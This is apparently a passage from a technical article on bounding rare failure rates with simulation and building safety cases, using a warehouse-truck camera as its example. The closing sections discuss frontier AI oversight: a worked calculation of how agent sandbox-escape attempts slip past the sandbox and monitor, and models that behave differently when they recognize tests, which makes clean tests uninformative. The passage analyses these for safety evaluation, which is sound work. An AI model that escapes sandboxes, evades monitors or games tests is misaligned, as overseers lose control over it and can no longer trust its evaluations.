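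Measuring P_miss is itself a rare-event problem, because showing that the real failure rate is around 10⁻⁵ requires showing that misses are about as rare. Each check needs a real test as well as a simulated one, and by the zero-failure bound, showing that P_miss is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 real tests without a miss. If none of those tests fails, they already show that the real failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ without the simulator. Importance sampling doesn't solve this on its own, because the tester knows which inputs fail in simulation but not which ones the simulator gets wrong.

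One way around the problem is to assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and to add α to the bound from the simulated runs. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) do this in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They tested α values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on a simulated four-legged robot, using a simulation with altered noise to stand in for reality, and the bound held whenever the true difference was at most α. When failures are rare, α makes up nearly all of the bound. After 30,000 simulated runs without a failure and with α = 0.05, the tester can claim only that the robot fails less than about 5% of the time. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult.

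A limit on the error in the margin works better than a limit on the error in the probability. If the real margin is never more than δ below the simulated one, every real failure has a simulated margin of at most δ, and

P_real ≤ P( simulated margin ≤ δ )

The toy system has a simulated failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ for δ = 0.2 and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for δ = 0.5. The tester can compute these bounds by the usual methods with a slightly stricter definition of failure.

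Justifying δ is the hard part. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between simulated and real dynamics that holds over the whole state space with a stated confidence. The chances of error add up across state variables, so with 12 variables and a 1% chance of error for each, the guaranteed confidence is only 88%. The bound applies to the average next state over random noise, but a rare failure may depend on extreme noise. To obtain δ, an engineer would also have to work out how one-step gaps accumulate over a whole run.

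### Combining real and simulated tests

Recent methods for testing robots combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, in which testers repeat each real test in simulation and run many additional simulations. The estimate has the same form as Renganathan and Booth's, but it uses the simulator in place of the surrogate and the pairs of real and simulated results for the correction. The confidence interval is valid for a finite number of tests if the real and simulated tests sample the same distribution of situations.

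Badithela and colleagues evaluated a robot arm that picks up objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 paired tests and 700 additional simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. Getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have taken over 25% more real tests. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in this experiment. In another experiment, where the correlation was near zero, simulation did not help.

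The gain can be larger when the simulator closely reconstructs recorded events. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real driving events at intersections with simulated versions and added 781 simulated events. For a measure of closest distance, the resulting estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events. The method adjusts the real average according to its correlation with the simulated one. Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this type and warn that it computes its interval using a variance estimated from few pairs, so the interval's stated confidence is not guaranteed.

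The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) doesn't need paired real and simulated tests. For each possible value of the true average, the algorithm bets against that value before every real test. If the value is correct, the winnings have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake, so the tester rules out a value when its winnings reach that level. The remaining values form the interval. A collection of simulators determines the size of the bets, and those that have predicted the real results well so far get more influence. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid at 95% confidence, even if the tester checks it after every test. The intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of other methods, with a spread of 16 points, and 32% narrower with 30 real tests or fewer.

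These experiments measured average scores and errors, and the gains largely disappear for rare failures. Suppose that a simulator detects 90% of a system's real failures and raises as many false alarms as it has misses. The difference between paired results then has a fifth of the variance of the real results. If the real failure rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, estimating it with a relative error of 10% would still take about 570,000 real tests, instead of 2.85 million.

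Betting has a similar limit. A bet against the claim that the failure probability is μ can multiply the winnings by at most 1/(1 − μ) when a test passes, because with a larger multiplier a failure could lose more than the bettor has. After n tests without a failure, the winnings are at most (1 − μ)⁻ⁿ, which reaches 20 only when (1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This is the zero-failure bound again, so even a perfect simulator can't reduce the number of real tests needed when none of them fails.

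To do better, the tester has to choose which inputs to test in reality. Misses are most plausible where the simulated margin is small. In the toy system, the safe inputs with a simulated margin of up to 0.5 have a total probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester reproduces 300 of them in reality, drawn in their operational proportions, and none fails, then at 95% confidence at most about 1% of this band fails in reality, and misses there add at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate.

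This works for differences that shift the frontier slightly, such as braking that is a little weaker than in the simulator, but not for failures whose cause is missing from the simulator, which may occur at inputs with a large simulated margin. Simulated results don't show where to look for these failures, and without further assumptions, showing that their probability is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 real tests drawn from operation.

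## Putting an estimated failure rate into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and contribute to a recent debate about applying it to the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

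An estimated failure rate can be part of the evidence, but it usually can't be compared directly with the target. The estimate gives failures of one component per simulated run, while the target may limit dangerous failures of a whole machine per hour of real operation. Converting the estimate into the target's terms takes several steps, and each needs its own justification.

### From simulated runs to failures per hour

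IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, sets its targets as safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates often or continuously, level 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level divides both limits by ten, down to a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for level 4.

Suppose the toy system is a camera that stops a driverless warehouse truck when someone steps into its path, and x₁ and x₂ are the errors in its distance and bearing readings. A laser scanner can also stop the truck, so the safety function fails only if both sensors miss the person. The argument might run as follows.

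| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the probability of a simulated margin of 0.2 or less | | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ per use |
| Real operation may produce such inputs up to three times as often as the model | × 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per use |
| Someone steps into the truck's path twice an hour | × 2 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| The scanner misses one in 100 of the people the camera misses | × 0.01 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |

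The result meets level 1. The first two rows contain allowances for errors in the simulator and in the operational distribution. Without them, the toy system's failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ would give a failure rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets level 2. To claim level 2, an engineer therefore has to justify smaller allowances, and more simulated runs would hardly help.

### The bound per use

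The first row comes from a million runs of direct simulation, of which about 81 have a margin of 0.2 or less. Each run either has such a margin or doesn't, so the binomial distribution gives an exact upper bound on the probability of such a run. The bound is the highest probability at which 81 or fewer such runs would still occur 5% of the time.

This calculation doesn't work with importance sampling. Dietrich and colleagues point out that a weighted failure no longer contributes 0 or 1, so binomial bounds do not apply, and they use their own bound instead. The guarantee can require more extra runs than the weighting saves. For the toy system's failure probability, the methods compare as follows with a million runs at 95% confidence.

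| Share of runs drawn directly from operation | Relative standard error | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (binomial bound) | 17% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 0.3% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The remaining runs in the second and third rows come from a proposal centered on the two most likely failures. They make the estimate far more precise, but the guaranteed bound is looser than with direct sampling alone because it must account for failure regions that the proposal misses. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the direct-sampling bound at about 3 million runs if half of them are direct, and at about 80 million if a tenth are.

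A safety case needs only an upper bound on the failure rate, so upper-bound certificates built from safe runs are attractive. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, recommends them when a bound is enough, but warns that it may be hard to guarantee that the region meant to enclose the failures contains all of them.

### Counting uses and backup failures

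The number of uses per hour depends on what counts as one use. The runway detector that Moss and colleagues tested missed the runway in an estimated 5.8 × 10⁻³ of images taken during an approach. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second during a one-minute approach. If misses were independent, 97% of approaches would contain at least one, and ten misses in a row would practically never happen. If a condition that lasts the whole approach, such as haze, determined whether the detector missed, 0.58% of approaches would contain only misses. The second case is far more dangerous, although the failure rate per image is the same.

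Consecutive images show almost the same glide angle and distance, so misses probably cluster. It is safer to treat the whole approach as one input and define failure as a miss that lasts long enough to matter. This makes the input longer, but the rate per approach then doesn't depend on assuming that misses are independent from image to image.

Backup systems raise the same problem. The last row of the table needs the scanner's miss rate among the people the camera misses, because dust can blind both sensors. If the scanner missed one person in 1,000 overall, using that rate instead would give 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and appear to meet level 2. Supporting the table's 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 camera failures, sampled in the proportions in which they occur in operation, with the scanner detecting the person every time. Direct sampling would need about 8.6 million simulated runs to collect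 that many failures. Splitting can collect them in fewer runs, provided that its chains are long enough for the copies to become independent.

Uncertainty also accumulates across the five numbers the argument depends on: the simulator's error in the margin, the bound on the simulated probability, the factor of three, the number of uses and the scanner's miss rate. If each holds with 95% confidence, we can guarantee only 75% confidence that all five hold. Raising each to 99% restores 95% overall. This loosens the bound on the simulated probability only slightly, from 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, but the scanner test then needs about 460 camera failures instead of about 300. There may be no experiment that could supply the extra confidence for the factor of three.

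### Whether software failures have a probability

An engineer used to IEC 61508 may reject the first row of the argument. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, which result from wear and similar processes, from systematic failures, which result from mistakes in specification or design. It sets numerical targets for the first kind and relies mainly on rigorous development to control the second. Software doesn't wear out, and the truck's network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so on this view the network either contains a fault or doesn't, and it makes no sense to assign the fault a rate.

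The randomness lies in the inputs. Nothing inside the toy system is random, but the sensor errors are, so nobody can predict when one will exceed 4. The failure region is fixed, and the failure probability is the chance that an input encountered in operation falls inside it. A language model that samples its replies adds randomness of its own, but the argument holds without it.

This reply justifies assigning a probability to software failure, but it brings in several conditions that hardware engineers can often take for granted.

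- The operational distribution has to be stable. If the warehouse changes its lighting, the failure probability changes although the software doesn't. An attacker who chooses the inputs follows no fixed distribution at all.
- The tests have to be independent. Suppose a dirty lens causes the failures and stays dirty for a whole shift. Then 30,000 clean tests collected over 300 shifts support only the claim that fewer than about 1% of shifts have the problem.
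- The software has to stay the same. A repair or a round of retraining can remove one failure region and create another.

The last condition is the hardest for learned systems, which developers retrain often. Some evidence can carry over, because

P_new ≤ P_old + P(the new version fails where the old one passed)

If a run's outcome depends only on the network's output, the new version cannot fail on an input where the old version passed and the two outputs match. A tester can therefore bound the last term by running both versions on the same operational inputs and counting disagreements, without judging which version is right. Showing that this term is below 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 inputs without a disagreement. A small software fix might pass such a test, but a retrained network probably wouldn't.

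### Adding up local failure rates

Because the reply makes everything depend on the inputs, some reliability models treat the inputs explicitly. They divide the input space into cells and write

P = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that operation produces an input in cell i, and rᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell. The weights together form the operational profile. For an image classifier, a cell can be the set of slightly altered versions of one picture, and splitting can estimate its local failure rate, as Webb and colleagues did for individual images.

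When the mix of conditions changes, only the weights change, as with the reweighting of stored runs. But the model does not reduce the testing that ordinary operation needs. For example, the toy system's inputs can be divided into a dangerous cell, where x₁ ≥ 3.5 or x₂ ≥ 4, and an ordinary cell that contains the rest. The dangerous cell has a weight of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. A thousand tests inside it produce about 135 failures, which gives its contribution to P to within 8%. A thousand tests in the ordinary cell produce none, so the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate below 0.3%. Because the ordinary cell holds nearly all of operation, the upper bound on the sum is also about 0.3%, nearly 100 times the true failure probability. Bringing the ordinary cell's contribution below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 tests without a failure, unless an analysis of the network proves that the network is safe there.

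Finer cells can make the bound worse. Suppose a tester divides operation into 100 equally likely cells and runs 300 tests in each without a failure. Averaging the 100 upper bounds gives 1%, while treating all 30,000 tests as one sample gives 0.01%. The pooled bound is valid here because each cell's share of the tests matches its share of operation, so the tester should calculate the bound from the whole sample and use the cells only to see where failures occur.

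For images, the cells have to be small enough that every image in a cell has the same correct answer. With 3,072 pixel values per image, nearly all such cells contain no recorded image, so the weights have to come from a description of the images that has far fewer dimensions. Any error in that description becomes an error in the operational profile, which testing inside the cells cannot correct.

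### Targets too low to test

The zero-failure bound shows how long a single machine would have to run to support each level's upper limit at 95% confidence.

| IEC 61508 level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

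A fleet of 1,000 trucks could accumulate the hours needed for level 2 in about four months and those needed for level 4 in 34 years, provided the software remained unchanged throughout.

A Bayesian calculation similarly shows that if all failure rates were equally plausible before testing, a machine that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Ten thousand hours without failure are therefore good evidence that the machine will run for another hundred, but weak evidence that it will run for another million.

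Simulation takes less time than road testing because it can skip the hours in which nobody steps into the truck's path. At two uses an hour, the 300 million hours for level 4 contain 600 million uses. Simulating them at one second each takes about a week on 1,000 machines. Arief needed about a month of simulation to compare vision models that are right 99.99% of the time, so even moderate targets can take a long time to test when the runs are slow.

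However, the simulated runs don't test the simulator. Even an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per use for its errors would be 20 times the bound of 5 × 10⁻⁹ that the runs support.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Two networks that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. If the second network also fails in just 1% of the cases where the first does, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to fail on the same ones. Verifying a system failure rate of 10⁻⁸ by direct testing takes 300 million uses without a system failure, whether the system contains one network or two.

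### The cost of doubt

A safety case rarely establishes its claim with certainty. Suppose it concludes that the failure probability is at most y, and a careful reader believes this with probability 1 − x. The reader's expected failure probability, which is the chance that the next use fails, then depends on what happens if the claim is false. In the worst case, a system for which the claim is false always fails, and one for which it is true fails with probability exactly y. The expected failure probability is then

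(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

For y = 10⁻⁶ and x = 0.05, the result is 0.050001. A claim of one failure in a million, held with 95% confidence, therefore guarantees only that the expected failure probability is at most about one in 20. The doubt x would have to be about one in a million to guarantee an expected value near one in a million.

The worst case is extreme, since nobody would submit a safety case for a system that always fails. But milder doubts can still account for most of the expected failure probability. Suppose the claimed limit is 10⁻⁶, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a cause of failure that would raise the failure probability to 10⁻³. The expected failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the claimed limit. Running more simulations to lower the claimed limit to 10⁻⁸ would reduce the expected value by only about a tenth.

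The reader has to judge the doubt x from all the evidence, including how the developers built the system, how well the simulator matches reality and whether the people who labeled failures made mistakes. x is different from the 5% error rate of a statistical test, which describes the test procedure and not this particular system.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real tests can quickly rule out most of the worst case, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies this effect. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution for the failure probability, and for rare failures the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one statement from the assessor, such as 95% belief that P is at most 10⁻⁶. It then gives the worst result over all priors consistent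 with that statement.

After n uses without a failure, finding the worst prior is straightforward. It puts the confident 95% exactly at y, the highest value the claim allows. The remaining 5% goes to a single value. If that value were close to 1, the clean tests would have ruled it out, and if it were close to y, it would do little harm. The worst choice is about 1/n above the final expected value, where a system still has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing all n tests. For more than a few tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is approximately

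y + x / ( e · n · (1 − x) )

with e ≈ 2.718. For a 95% belief in a limit of 10⁻⁶:

| Failure-free uses | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the worst case is within a factor of three of the claim. Without the prior belief, the same tests support only an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate. Twenty trucks that each encounter two people an hour would reach 10,000 uses in about ten days of continuous driving. A camera failure during this period need not hurt anyone if the scanner stops the truck.

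The simulated estimate and its allowances support the initial belief, and the real uses reduce the damage if that belief is wrong. The real uses have to be new, because counting ones that already informed the initial belief would use the same evidence twice.

The result still depends heavily on the initial belief. With a 50% belief instead of 95%, the worst case after 10,000 clean uses is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. Prior belief helps less if the assessor wants confidence in a limit rather than a low expected value. Turning a 90% belief that P is below 10⁻⁷ into 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 830,000 clean uses, compared with 3 million without any prior belief. Starting from a 50% belief takes 3.3 million, so the prior belief no longer helps.

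The method's bound is conservative only over the prior distributions that agree with the assessor's statement, and that statement may be wrong. Suppose an assessor claims 95% confidence that the failure probability of the truck's camera is at most 10⁻⁶, when it is actually 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The camera has a 70% chance of passing 10,000 uses without a failure, and the method would then give an upper bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, a twelfth of the true value.

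A single failure during the tests also makes this simple form of the calculation useless. The worst-case prior then puts the confident 95% at a failure probability of exactly zero, which the observed failure rules out. All belief moves to the remaining 5%, which could be at any failure probability up to 1. To continue, the assessor has to specify more of the prior, for instance how likely the failure probability is to exceed 10⁻³.

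### What regulators and AI developers ask for

In existing practice, simulated failure rates play a supporting role. For example, Moss and colleagues' method supplements aircraft certification. Under the automotive standard ISO/PAS 21448, a developer can use a simulated rate to help show that unsafe situations are sufficiently implausible, but must first justify the operational distribution and the simulator.

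Developers of large AI models have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

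Summaries of the guidelines describe safeguards and procedures, with no numerical limit on failures. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes these requirements:

- monitoring with high recall for known kinds of misaligned behavior, meaning that it catches a large share of the cases that occur;
- an automatic pause in training if nobody responds to a priority alert in time;
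- a dissenting report in which another team member looks for holes in the argument;
- a veto for each of the senior leaders who review the safety case.

The headings listed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, also include no failure rate. The closest thing to one is the monitor's recall, since a monitor that catches 99% of cases misses 1%, and that 1% could be one factor in a chain like the truck's.

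OpenAI's later account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), has the structure of such a chain but not the numbers. It describes four layers of protection and judges whether together they are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. After a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts are a form of falsification, so their results don't give an escape rate for training.

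Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one training episode out of 10,000, the sandbox stops 99% of the attempts, and the monitor catches 99% of the rest before they do harm. Undetected escapes then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per episode, so a developer that runs ten million episodes a day should expect one every ten days. But an attempt that gets past the sandbox may be of a kind that the monitor's designers did not foresee. If the monitor catches only half of those, the developer should expect five undetected escapes a day. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's catch rate on attempts that get past the sandbox, which its recall on ordinary test cases does not provide.

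How the developer defines an incident affects how well it can measure these rates. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts also takes far fewer episodes. In the example, estimating the attempt rate to within 10% takes about a million episodes, whereas estimating the rate of undetected escapes directly would take about ten billion. But thezvi doubts that even the full list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

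Reinforcement learning also changes the model during the run that the safety case covers, so a failure rate estimated on an earlier version may no longer hold. In a small-scale example from Uesato and colleagues, a humanoid's failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

A language model, unlike the truck's camera, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the zero-failure bound assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in operation. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether a model does this. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean tests are informative, and the limit they support on the failure rate rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean tests supports a limit.
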